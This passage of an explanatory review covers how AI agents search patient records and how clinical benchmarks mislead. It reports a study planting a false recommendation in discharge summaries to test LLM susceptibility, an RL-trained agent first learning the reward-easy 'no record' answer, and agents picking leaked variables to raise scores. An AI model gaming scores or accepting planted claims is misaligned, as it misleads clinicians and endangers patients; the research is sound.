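The researchers compared it with CheckEHR, which was published with EHRCon and checks notes by writing database queries. In the scores below, both programs ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost Google model from 2025. For both recall and precision, an entity counts only if the program also labeled it correctly. Another language model graded the results and accepted any clinically reasonable match.

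| | Discharge summaries | Physician notes | Nursing notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EHR-Inspector, recall | 77.4% | 79.6% | 72.5% |
| EHR-Inspector, precision | 71.7% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| CheckEHR, recall | 48.8% | 28.1% | 38.1% |
| CheckEHR, precision | 65.1% | 35.9% | 64.5% |

Marking that required exact agreement with the annotators lowered EHR-Inspector's scores by 6 to 9 points. The choice of model mattered more. With GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, recall was 30% or lower on all three types of note, hardly better than CheckEHR's. On the simpler EHRCon data, EHR-Inspector reached an F1 of 86.4, against about 61 for CheckEHR.

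These scores don't show how many discrepancies EHR-Inspector catches, because a correct "consistent" label counts as much as a correct "inconsistent" one. In the physician notes, 84% of entities were consistent, so a program that found every entity and labeled them all "consistent" would have had 84% of the labels right without detecting any discrepancies.

The most common error was stopping the search too early. An agent that stops after one query may report a fact as missing from the tables when it is in a row the agent never requested. Time also mattered. Without the tools for retrieving records by time and value, F1 fell from 74.8 to 71.3 on the 22 notes set aside for development. Precision fell from 72.3% to 62.9% without the step that removes past and planned events.

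### Copied text

When a note and a table disagree, a second note can help an agent settle the matter only if whoever wrote it checked the fact again, and much of the text in medical notes is copied. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed all 104 million notes written at one Pennsylvania health system from 2015 to 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By that measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.

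Some of this duplication is harmless, because shared templates also produce identical runs of words. But the method misses anything a doctor paraphrased. Of the duplicated text, 45.9% came from a note by a different author, so notes signed by two people may repeat a single observation.

Suppose one note in ten is wrong about whether a patient still takes a drug. If two doctors ask the patient independently, the chance that both notes are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the second doctor instead pastes the first doctor's sentence, the chance is 10%, however many later notes repeat it. An agent that treats each note as independent evidence would become more and more confident in the same mistake. It could avoid this by running the ten-word comparison itself, counting each shared passage once and dating it from its first appearance.

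Copied passages also become outdated. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, studied an American intensive care unit where the share of copied text in notes by residents (doctors in training) rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 of these notes with orders, laboratory results and medication records from the previous 24 hours, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 28% contradicted what had happened, and 11% had once been true but no longer were. Only one person reviewed the notes, and omissions are more often a matter of opinion than contradictions are.

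Software that drafts notes from a recorded conversation may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied text in emergency notes that doctors wrote with such software, but did not check whether the notes were accurate.

### A false recommendation in a real note

A note can also conflict with medical knowledge, even if nothing else in the patient's record contradicts it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested this in a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they took real discharge summaries from MIMIC and added one fabricated recommendation to each. In the summary for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet, the fabricated advice was to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. They also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors.

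Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group behind the study, says it tested nine models, but press reports on the published paper say 20. According to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of the discharge summaries and 8.9% of the Reddit posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at about 32% overall and 63.6% for the worst model. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had the lowest rate, at 10.6%.

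According to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a trade-press summary, the basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. So the models missed the false advice even when told to look for it. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Current models probably accept fewer false claims than these averages suggest.

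Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes that these models' responses depend more on how a claim is worded than on whether it is correct. The comparison between discharge summaries and Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the false claims were different. The Reddit myths included putting garlic in the rectum, which is easier to recognise as bad advice than drinking a glass of cold milk. The doctors' invented cases were also clinical, but the models accepted few of the false claims in them. Putting the same false claim in both a discharge summary and a Reddit post would be a better test.

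### Text against images and numbers

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) directly tested conflicts between images and text in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*. They asked models to classify chest X-rays from MIMIC as normal or abnormal, with accompanying text. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they replaced the image instead, accuracy barely changed, at 82%. Guessing would give 50%, so 18% means GPT-5 usually gave the answer the text implied.

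How worrying this is depends on what the text was. Restrepo and colleagues describe it in one place as the patient's clinical history and in another as the radiology report. If the text was the report, it was reasonable for a model that was right only 67% of the time from the image alone to prefer it. A doctor who received a report that plainly didn't fit the image would suspect a mix-up, but the models could only answer "normal" or "abnormal".

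*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests how accurate and misleading text affects models' readings of chest X-rays. A radiologist prepared 240 cases with accurate and misleading versions of the same documents, such as an earlier report or a draft note. Ten models then had to choose one of 12 findings. GPT-5.5 was right 30.4% of the time from the image alone, 70.8% with an accurate draft note and 10.8% with a misleading one.

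The researchers also did a separate analysis of the cases that a model had answered correctly from the image alone. Averaged over the ten models, misleading text turned 46% to 78% of these answers into wrong ones, depending on the type of document. Misleading images, such as another patient's earlier X-ray, did so in 36% to 62% of cases. The bigger difference was in which wrong answer the models chose. When misleading text changed an answer, the new answer matched the false finding in the text 74.6% of the time, but when a misleading image did, the new answer matched the finding the image was meant to suggest only 17.6% of the time. The images therefore mostly made the models less stable without steering them to a particular mistake. These rates are based on few cases, since even the best model read only 36% of the images correctly.

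Models can do much better when their task is to find the conflict. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a model trained to compare statements in a report with evidence from the image. It flagged 97.7% of 262 inconsistent items and wrongly flagged 0.6% of 262 consistent ones. Half the test items were inconsistent, which would be unusual in a hospital. If 1 item in 100 were inconsistent, the same rates would produce about 98 correct flags and 59 false alarms per 10,000 items.

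The evidence on conflicts between text and numbers comes from invented data and small models. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on a series of 16 risk readings and a written summary that contradicted them. Models of the Qwen3 family tended to follow the numbers, while Llama and Mistral relied more on the text. Nearly all did better when the correct source came last in the prompt. The models also made better use of dates than of warnings that a source was corrupted or incomplete. An agent built on such a model could reach different conclusions about the same patient depending on whether it opened the note or the table first.

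### Rules an agent could follow

The simplest rule, trusting the newest entry, works when two sources describe different dates. For example, today's order to stop a drug should replace last week's prescription. The rule fails when the newest note contains old text. In one of Grattan and colleagues' examples, a progress note contained "holding quetiapine", meaning doctors had paused this antipsychotic, but the medication record showed that the patient was still receiving it. In another, "No new imaging" was copied from a note two days older, although the patient had had two scans or X-rays in the past 24 hours. The agent needs to know when a statement was first written, which the note's date doesn't show.

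New literature needs similar caution. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that compares a model's own answer with one from local sources and one from a fresh search. When the answer from the fresh search contradicts the other two, the system accepts it only if the new evidence addresses the question directly, comes from a credible source and explicitly supports the new conclusion.

An agent could also choose its source by the type of fact. It might rely on the medication record for which drugs a nurse gave and on the notes for why a doctor stopped one. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) applied a version of this rule to filling in clinical registries. The researchers worked out which documents suited each type of question, gave the model only those, and told it to decline to answer when unsure. But the model then can't detect conflicts with documents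 it wasn't given.

Allergies show how a rule based on the type of fact can go wrong. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) points out that recorded penicillin allergies are often inaccurate. Patients with this label have more antibiotic-resistant infections, partly because doctors give them broader-spectrum antibiotics instead. An agent that always trusts a recorded allergy would be less likely to overlook a real one, which could kill the patient, but it would also help to keep harmful mistakes in the record.

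Showing both sides is appropriate when experts really disagree. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). When asked whether doctors still recommend graded exercise therapy, a programme of steadily increasing activity, the system cites the British guideline, which advises against it. The system also flags that a report from the German institute IQWiG conflicts with the guideline, and displays the two passages side by side.

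The same approach would be useless for routine differences between notes and tables. In Jiang and colleagues' data, an agent that showed both sources whenever the drug name didn't match exactly at the same visit would present 83% of medication mentions as conflicts. Showing both sides would also give the planted false advice about cold milk the same standing as correct treatment.

Asking a clinician can recover facts that nobody wrote down, such as a decision from a ward round, but an agent could easily have too many questions. The discharge summaries in EHR-ReasonCon had an average of 38 inconsistent entities each, and a doctor is unlikely to answer that many questions carefully. The agent would have to settle differences in names and dates itself, and ask only when the answer could change the patient's treatment.

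Clinicians may not know the answer either. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinical researchers who used language models to extract facts from notes needed hours of discussion with technical staff to select the right notes. In at least one project, they had no solution for conflicting answers the model extracted. Sometimes it is better to ask the patient. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) criticises tests that treat the record as infallible, and proposes an agent that keeps checking it against what the patient reports. For the confused woman with low sodium, that would mean asking her daughter about the thiazide, while doctors start the saline without waiting for the reply.

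## How does an agent search tables, notes, images and literature?

A patient's whole record is usually too long to put in a prompt. The MIMIC patients in *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) had about 9,000 FHIR resources each. As text, an average record came to about 3 million tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. Yet 80% of the benchmark's questions needed two resources or fewer. An agent therefore has to request the right few resources, and it sees only the parts of the record that its tool calls return.

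### Linking entries by patient, visit and time

A patient number connects all entries about one person, and an encounter number connects the entries from one visit or admission. Some entries, such as a letter from another hospital, have no encounter number, so the agent has to place them by date.

Searching by visit causes more trouble than searching by patient number. An emergency visit and the admission that follows it can be two separate encounters in FHIR, so a search limited to the admission could miss a sodium value measured in the emergency department. The agent also has to know the standard's terms, because FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished" and a search for "completed" visits finds nothing.

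*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of explaining the word "finished" to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The model attempted 3,600 pairs of tasks on simulated patients, and the two tasks in each pair differed only in whether they included the explanation. In each task, it had to decide whether the record supported a claim, refuted it, contained conflicting evidence or left it open, and it had to cite exactly the right entries. The explanation raised the success rate from 40.7% to 51.3%.

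But among claims that the record left open, the share that the agent labelled correctly fell from 49.2% to 29.3% when it was given the explanation. The likely reason is that, without the explanation, many searches failed and the agent answered "insufficient evidence", which happened to be correct. With the explanation, it could find the visit but may have misread the records. A test that scored only the answers would have counted the failed searches as successes.

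Testing an agent on old records also requires a prediction cut-off, and the agent must not see anything recorded after it. Suppose the agent has to predict whether the invented patient with low sodium will need intensive care, using only what was recorded by 11:00 on the day she arrived. Every tool has to apply that cut-off. If the laboratory search stops at 11:00 but the note search does not, the agent can read the answer in her discharge summary. Filtering by encounter does not prevent this, because staff write the discharge summary and billing codes after she leaves but file them under the same encounter number as the admission note.

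The time the filter uses also matters. Blood taken at 10:40 may not have a result until 11:30. A FHIR Observation can hold both times, but the standard date filter uses the time when the blood was taken, so it would let the agent see the result before any doctor could.

*ClinEnv* (2026) builds the cut-off into its simulated hospital. It divides an admission into stages and limits the agent to the current stage's time window. A request for a test from outside that window returns nothing. For the patient's history, the agent can question a simulated patient and use the discharge summaries from any earlier admissions. FHIR-AgentBench states the current time in the question when the question depends on it, so the agent has to filter the records by time itself.

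### Searching tables

*EHRNavigator* (Qian, Giuffre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can work with a database it has not seen before. A language model first inspects the schema, meaning the tables, their columns and the keys that connect them, and writes a short description of each table. The system embeds the question and the descriptions, then selects the tables whose descriptions match the question most closely. It fetches one sample row from each selected table, because column names don't show how the hospital writes its values. The model then writes a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, and rewrites it if the database returns an error.

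For the invented patient's sodium, the query might be:

```sql
SELECT result_time, value
FROM lab_results
WHERE patient_id = 1074
  AND test_code = '2951-2'
  AND result_time <= '2026-03-14 11:00'
ORDER BY result_time DESC;
```

The line with the code is the riskiest. The LOINC code 2951-2 covers sodium measured in serum or plasma, but a blood-gas machine measures it in whole blood, which has a different code. A query with the wrong code runs without an error and returns an empty table, just as it would if nobody had done the test. Drug names cause the same problem. A doctor may ask about Lopressor when the table lists metoprolol tartrate, the drug's generic name. In *From Conversation to Query Execution*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2026) call this problem value mismatch and treat it and vague questions as the two main obstacles to using such agents. An agent can reduce the risk by first listing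 the codes and names in this patient's entries, then choosing among them.

Once the agent has the rows, it can write a short program to count them or average their values. In *EHRAgent* (2024), an early example, a model writes code, runs it and corrects it after an error. Some agents can also call ready-made programs. Fan and colleagues describe AgentMD, which chooses from a collection of clinical risk calculators.

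*EHRStruct*, by Yang, Zhao and Shen, tested 20 models, none newer than 2025, on 2,200 examples covering 11 kinds of task. The paper's own method, EHRMaster, has the model plan its steps, match them to columns and write code where that helps. On three data aggregation tasks, Google's Gemini 1.5 was right 21–41% of the time alone and 94–96% with EHRMaster. The newer Gemini 2.5 rose from 82–92% to 95–97%, so the method helped the newer model less.

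Code helped little on tasks that depend on medical knowledge, such as assessing a diagnosis or planning treatment. On these, Gemini 2.5 with EHRMaster had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5. EHRStruct gives the model the relevant tables, so it doesn't test whether an agent could find them.

Recent models make few mistakes on simple lookups in a database whose layout is known. *HypEHR* (Liu, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system using GPT-5.2 to write SQL correctly answered about 96% of a set of table questions on MIMIC patients.

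### Searching through a hospital's record interface

An agent in a hospital is more likely to reach the data through FHIR than through SQL. The sodium query then becomes a request such as `Observation?patient=1074&code=2951-2`. The server returns nested resources with references to one another, and the agent may need several more requests to follow them.

FHIR-AgentBench tests this with 2,931 questions, each about a single MIMIC patient. The questions come from an earlier collection gathered from hospital staff. The table shows how o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, performed with different tools. "Entries found" is recall, the share of the needed resources that the agent retrieved.

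| Method | Entries found | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One detailed query | 43% | 25% |
| One request for all entries of a type, then code | 58% | 33% |
| Several requests, no code | 71% | 20% |
| Several requests, with code | 68% | 50% |

The agent found the most entries but gave the fewest correct answers when it made several requests without using code. This is partly because each request returned every entry of one type, so about two thirds of what the agent retrieved was irrelevant, and the model had to read through it without code to help.

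Agents typically fail by looking in the wrong place or under the wrong code, so data that exists appears to be missing. One agent was asked how often a patient had output from an ostomy (a surgical opening in the abdomen). It searched the procedures, found no match among 98 entries and answered zero. The correct answer was 68, but the hospital stores these measurements as observations, not procedures. Another agent looked for a respiratory rate under its standard LOINC code, but the hospital used its own code. A third was asked to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach drug, during the last hospital visit, and answered zero. There was one, but the drug's name was in a separate resource that the agent did not open.

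*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores on 424 of these questions. Gemini 3 Flash reached 52%, and GLM-5, a large open model, reached 59%. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, by letting it attempt questions repeatedly and rewarding correct answers. Its score rose from 20% to 77%.

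For 110 of the 424 questions, the correct answer is that no matching record exists, so an agent that always gave that answer would score 26%. During training, the model learned this answer first because it was the easiest way to earn a reward. Even after training, it did not reliably follow the reference from a prescription to the drug's name. It also learned the conventions of one server with 100 patients, and might do worse at a hospital that fills in the fields differently.

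*FHIR-Hopper* arranges the record as a graph ordered by time, gives the model a ranked extract and provides tools for looking up the rest. It had the highest accuracy on three FHIR tests while using about 20,000 tokens per question, typically a tenth of what the strongest competing search method used on long records.

*MedAgentBench* (2025) also requires the agent to act. It has 300 tasks, such as finding a laboratory value or placing an order, for 100 patients whose records contain over 700,000 entries in total. Current models score close to the maximum. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94.0% for a specialised medical model and 93.7% for the best general one. The specialised model's base version often chose the right action but left out a required field or entered a wrong code, so the server rejected the order. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that MedAgentBench's second version added calculation tools,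 a memory of past failures and 300 new multi-step tasks. According to *GRASP* (2026), these tasks include safety rules and orders that must be consistent with one another.

Longer tasks are still much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 tasks from cases in which a family doctor at Stanford asked a specialist for advice. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of them, and models released since probably do better. Of the steps it failed, only 10% were retrieval, while 42.5% were clinical reasoning. The most common retrieval failure was not requesting the data.

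Some failures in reasoning may also start with a poor search. Claude Opus 4.6, which came second with 32%, sometimes contradicted the record, for example by saying a patient was not taking a type of stomach drug that the record listed. GPT-5.5 made about 42 calls per task and Opus 4.6 about 25, so a more thorough search may explain part of the difference in their results. It can't explain all of it, because Kimi K2.6 also made about 42 calls and completed only 17% of the tasks.

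### Searching notes

Notes don't store facts in columns, so a program has to find the passage that contains the fact. The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. An agent can repeat the search with new terms after reading the first results.

The software first splits each note into passages, usually of a few hundred words, and indexes them. This can separate a sentence from its context. If one passage ends with "Family history" and the next starts with "lung cancer", the cancer seems to be the patient's own. Developers therefore let passages overlap, or attach the section heading, date and author to each one.

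Keyword ranking places passages higher when they contain the search terms, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It works well for drug names and abbreviations but misses passages that use different words for the same thing. A search for the whole word "hydrochlorothiazide" would not find a note that says only "thiazide". Ranking by embedding can find passages with a similar meaning, but it can also treat "taking a thiazide" and "stopped her thiazide" as close matches.

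Many systems combine the two. One common formula gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adds them. A passage ranked first in one list and 40th in the other gets 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026 points. A passage ranked fifth in both gets 2/65, or about 0.031, so it places higher in the combined list.

Filters for date and note type work best when applied before ranking, since otherwise old notes can fill the list of results. To find a drug that a patient recently stopped, for example, an agent might search only admission notes and clinic letters from the past three months. The last step is to check whether the text negates the search term. Simple programs look for words such as "no" or "denies" near the term, while a language model can read the whole sentence, provided that the passage contains all of it.

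EHRNavigator searches the notes after the tables and adds the table results to the search terms. If the medication table lists hydrochlorothiazide, the note search looks for passages close to both the question and that drug. Qian and colleagues tested the system on DrugEHRQA, a set of questions about medicines in MIMIC, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Where the answer is | Everything in the prompt | EHRNavigator |
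| --- | --- | --- |
| Tables | 76.5% | 94.9% |
| Notes | 34.7% | 52.4% |
| Both | 39.9% | 51.0% |

For table questions, GPT-4o received the full database layout and had to write a query unaided. Ordinary RAG scored 44.5% on the note questions.

These scores understate how often the system found the evidence, because an answer had to match the expected wording exactly. When Qian and colleagues trained another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to phrase its answers in the expected way, its score on questions that needed both sources rose from 47.0% to 81.3%, although the search was unchanged. In 100 cases they checked by hand, the table search failed five times and the note search three times. In another six, the system had the evidence but answered incorrectly.

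EHRNavigator correctly answered 86 of 100 questions from doctors about records from Yale New Haven Hospital, typically in about 12 seconds. The questions were about laboratory results and drugs, so this is weak evidence of how well it searches notes. Eight of the 14 errors involved the wrong visit. For instance, when a patient's last visit had no laboratory results, the system sometimes took them from an earlier one. In three other errors, the fact was in a free-text column that the SQL query didn't interpret. Doctors could get the correct answer in every case by narrowing the question or splitting it up, but they would first have to notice the error.

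*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can read several notes and name the source of each answer. Models answer 8,036 multiple-choice questions, presented in conversations, about 967 MIMIC patients with one to five discharge summaries each. After each question, they must name the note and section that support the answer. GPT-5.4 answered 98.3% of the questions correctly and named the right source for 88.4%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.9% and 93.2%.

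The prompt includes all of a patient's summaries, so these scores measure how well the models read when search is already perfect. Even so, the 24 models' average accuracy was 8.9 points lower for patients with five summaries than for those with one. The gap between answers and sources matters because a doctor who follows a wrong reference may find nothing, or may find a different fact and not notice.

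### Examining images

The easiest way for an agent to use an image is to read the radiologist's report, though the report has the omissions described earlier. A new image may not have a report yet.

The agent can also send the image to a specialised program. A classifier returns a score for each finding on a fixed list, such as 0.8 for "mass" and 0.1 for "fluid". A localiser marks where on the image the finding is. Both can report only the findings on their lists. A score of 0.8 for "mass" does not mean an 80% chance of cancer.

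A model that accepts images can also view the X-ray directly and answer any question about it, though less reliably. In the test by Lee, Kim and Choi described earlier, GPT-5.5 misread most X-rays when it had only the image. For a CT scan, the agent must also choose which of several hundred slices to view. It must choose a contrast setting too, because lung and bone show up at different ones.

In that test, misleading text made GPT-5.5 even less accurate. An agent that reads the report before viewing the image may repeat the report's mistake and appear to confirm it. It would be safer to analyze the image in a separate request, without the report in the prompt, and then compare the results.

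### Searching the literature

An agent builds a literature query from facts about the patient, but a query with too many of them finds nothing. No study is likely to cover confused 74-year-old women with a sodium of 121, a stopped thiazide and a lung mass. A useful query includes only the clinical problem and the decision to be made, for example `hyponatremia AND "inappropriate ADH syndrome" AND treatment`. The agent adds terms if the search returns too many papers and drops terms if it returns too few. The query usually goes to a server outside the hospital, so it should not contain names, dates or record numbers.

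The agent then has to judge whether the people in a study resemble the patient. A trial in outpatients with mildly low sodium provides little evidence about someone who is confused with a sodium of 121. Many trials exclude patients with cancer or kidney disease, and the abstract may not mention it, so the agent should read the eligibility criteria, which often means fetching the full paper. It should also check the type of study, since the dispute over how fast to raise sodium is based on observational data.

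### The low-sodium patient, one call at a time

A search for the invented patient could go as follows. Any results not in the earlier description of her case are also invented.

1. **Current visit.** `Encounter?patient=1074&status=in-progress` returns an emergency visit that began at 09:20 today.
2. **Sodium.** `Observation?patient=1074&code=2951-2&_sort=-date` returns 121 mmol/L today and 138 in January. Because the agent did not limit the request to today's visit, it can see that the sodium fell within the past two months. It next looks for a drug that could be responsible.
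3. **Medicines.** `MedicationRequest?patient=1074&status=active` returns hydrochlorothiazide. The entry shows only that someone ordered the drug, so the agent needs to check the notes.
4. **Notes.** A search of recent notes for "hydrochlorothiazide", "thiazide", "HCTZ" and "water tablet" finds the daughter's statement that the patient stopped it a month ago. The effect wears off within two weeks, so the agent looks for another cause. If the note had said that she still took it, the thiazide would have remained the leading explanation.
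5. **Urine tests.** A search for urine sodium and urine concentration returns nothing. SIADH can't be diagnosed without them, so the agent lists them as missing and does not assume that they are normal.
6. **Chest image.** `ImagingStudy?patient=1074` returns an X-ray from this morning that has no report yet. The agent opens the image and finds a possible mass, which a radiologist has to confirm.
7. **Literature.** A search for treatment of low sodium returns the British guidance, with its limit on how fast to raise it. Another paper lists low potassium among the risk factors for osmotic demyelination.
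8. **Potassium.** The agent returns to the laboratory table, which it had no reason to search for potassium before, and finds a value of 3.1 mmol/L. This is low, so her doctors have a further reason not to exceed the limit.

The search helps with decisions after the emergency treatment, such as which tests to order and whether the thiazide caused the problem. A program that sent one fixed query to every source would probably have missed the daughter's statement, because the medication table gave the reason to look for it. Tasks in which the agent has to reach a diagnosis or treatment plan from the raw record, like those in *AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), require many steps in which one finding prompts the next search.

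### How errors multiply

Suppose that the answer depends on four of these retrievals: the sodium, the medication, the daughter's statement and the X-ray. If each succeeds 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all four succeed is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

An agent that looks reliable on each source would then lack at least one needed fact for about one patient in three.

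However, failures are seldom independent. Suppose each of four retrievals succeeds for 90% of patients. If a single cause, such as a wrong patient number, is behind every failure, the four succeed or fail together, and all four succeed for 90% of patients. If no two ever fail for the same patient, all four succeed for 60%. The true figure lies between these two.

A sequence of dependent steps can succeed less than 60% of the time, because an early mistake may lower the chance of success at later steps below 90%. If the medication search returns nothing, the agent has no reason to search the notes for a thiazide, and its chance of finding the daughter's statement falls well below 90%. But it can sometimes recover if another note repeats the missing fact.

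EHRNote-ChatQA provides some evidence of such dependence, although it tests reading rather than search. Averaged over the 24 models, accuracy was 83.3% after a correct answer and 74.9% after a wrong one. This gap is partly by design, because the test includes wrong options that follow from earlier mistakes. A gap would also appear if some patients' cases were harder than others. GPT-5.4 got both the answer and its source right on 87.4% of questions. If its errors were independent, it would complete an average conversation of about eight questions without a mistake roughly 33% of the time. It did so 38.5% of the time, so its errors were somewhat concentrated in the same conversations.

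Successes and failures cluster by task much more strongly in PhysicianBench. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks in a typical run and 28% in all three runs. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, it would have completed only about 10% in all three. Because the agent tends to fail on the same tasks, running it again helps less than one would expect from its 46% success rate.

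Retrying a single search can help more. If the agent noticed every failed retrieval and its second attempt also worked 90% of the time, each retrieval would succeed 99% of the time and all four would succeed 96% of the time. But the agent can only retry when it notices the failure. A misspelt column name produces an error message, while a wrong code or the wrong visit produces an empty list or another visit's results. *A Deterministic Multi-Stage Retrieval Pipeline for Longitudinal EHR Question Answering* splits the search into four stages and measures each one separately to find out where facts get lost. An agent at work can make a simpler check by repeating an empty search without the code or the visit filter, and reporting a fact as missing only if the wider search also finds nothing.

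## Why can a good score on one source mislead?

A system can score well on a medical test and still do badly with a patient's whole record. The test may contain only questions that one source can answer. Its makers may have found the evidence in advance, or included documents written after the decision. Or the test may supply several sources when one is enough to answer the question.

### Tests made from one source

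Researchers who build a test from notes write questions that can be answered from notes. Suppose doctors on a ward ask 100 questions, of which 60 need only the notes, 20 need only the tables and 20 need both. A system that reads notes perfectly but can't read tables would score 100% on a test made from notes, but would answer only 60 of the ward's questions. A system that reads only tables, also perfectly, would score 100% on a table test but answer only 20 on the ward. Running the two side by side would cover 80, because neither can combine a note with a table.

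The notes-only system may also fail to decline the other 40 questions. If asked for today's potassium, it could report a value that a doctor copied into a note last week. A test made from notes can't reveal this error, because every question in it has an answer in the notes.

The most popular tests have used a single source. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, a review of datasets, counted citations up to September 2023. emrQA, which uses notes, had 151, and MIMICSQL, which uses tables, had 51. DrugEHRQA, which has questions that need both, had five, though it was also newer.

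### Evidence that someone has already found

When a test prompt already includes the right passage, the agent doesn't have to find it. If the prompt about the invented patient with low sodium includes her daughter's statement that the thiazide was stopped a month ago, the test measures whether the model knows that the drug is then an unlikely cause, but not whether an agent that had read "active" in the medication table would check the notes.

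Curated input also gives a hint about which details matter, because the person who selected it would include a sentence about an old blood-pressure drug only if it was relevant. In the full record, that sentence might be one of thousands.

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when it has the evidence and none when it doesn't. If it finds the evidence for only 60% of questions, it will answer 57% correctly, but it will still score 95% on a test that supplies the evidence. The best models showed a similar gap, scoring far higher on EHRNote-ChatQA than on PhysicianBench, where they had to search. But the PhysicianBench tasks are also harder in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much searching lowers scores.

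### Answers that someone wrote down later

A test can also give away the answer by including a discharge summary or final diagnosis codes, which staff usually complete after the patient has left.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three simple models to predict which MIMIC patients would die in hospital, using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. The models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than published models that also had laboratory values, vital signs and other data. The most informative codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Nobody could use such a model to predict deaths during a stay, because the final codes don't exist until the stay is over.

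One of the models also used a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that this code signals a low risk of death because staff document minor problems when a patient is stable.

A review covered 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC. Of the 92 that predicted an event within the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes, although MIMIC's documentation warns against this. The review doesn't show how much each study's score depended on the codes.

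Leaving out codes and discharge summaries doesn't remove every clue. For AgentEHR, Liao and colleagues also deleted the columns for discharge time, discharge destination and time of death. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports a less obvious leak in an earlier version of its model. The model was meant to predict deaths from the first 48 hours of intensive care, but its input included the total length of the stay. Longer stays are associated with death, and nobody knows the length of a stay until it ends.

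Agents that build prediction models may themselves choose such variables because doing so raises the score. *LeakBench* (2026) tests for this and cites a case in which adding leaked variables raised a model's AUPRC, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0.242 to 0.444.

The labels used to score a model can also come from the wrong hospital admission. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examined a dataset that pairs chest X-rays with hospital records. Only 36.0% of the X-rays had diagnosis labels from their own admission, while 31.9% had labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. A model could therefore be marked wrong for missing a disease that the patient developed years after the X-ray. Using labels from the X-ray's own admission would change at least one label for 36.8% of the images.

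Even when a model uses only data available at the time of prediction, it can score well by repeating what doctors have already decided. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that progress notes often mention discharge plans before the patient leaves. If this morning's note reads "home tomorrow", a model can predict discharge by repeating it. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that learns from the antibiotics doctors have already started. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A bed manager can use a program that collects discharge plans, but a sepsis alarm is of little use if it goes off only after treatment has begun.

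Ramadan and colleagues advise researchers to filter entries by when the record system stored them, and to state when each type of data became available. Flags that mark a diagnosis as "present on admission" don't solve the problem, because coders add them after assigning the codes.

Testers can also catch a system using evidence before it is released. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) gives every piece of evidence a random four-character identifier. A system that cites the identifier of an unreleased item has almost certainly seen it too early, since the code is very hard to guess. This doesn't catch a system that uses unreleased evidence without citing it.

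### Questions that a model can answer without the image

A test that supplies an image, a case history and a question may not require a model to use all three. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 7,706 multiple-choice questions with images from six medical datasets. They ran 13 setups of open models, counting a model's thinking and ordinary modes separately, and withheld different parts of each question. They also tested GPT-5.4. Random guessing would score about 22%.

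| What the model received | Average of open models | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image, question and answer options | 62.63% | 73.3% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 61.6% |
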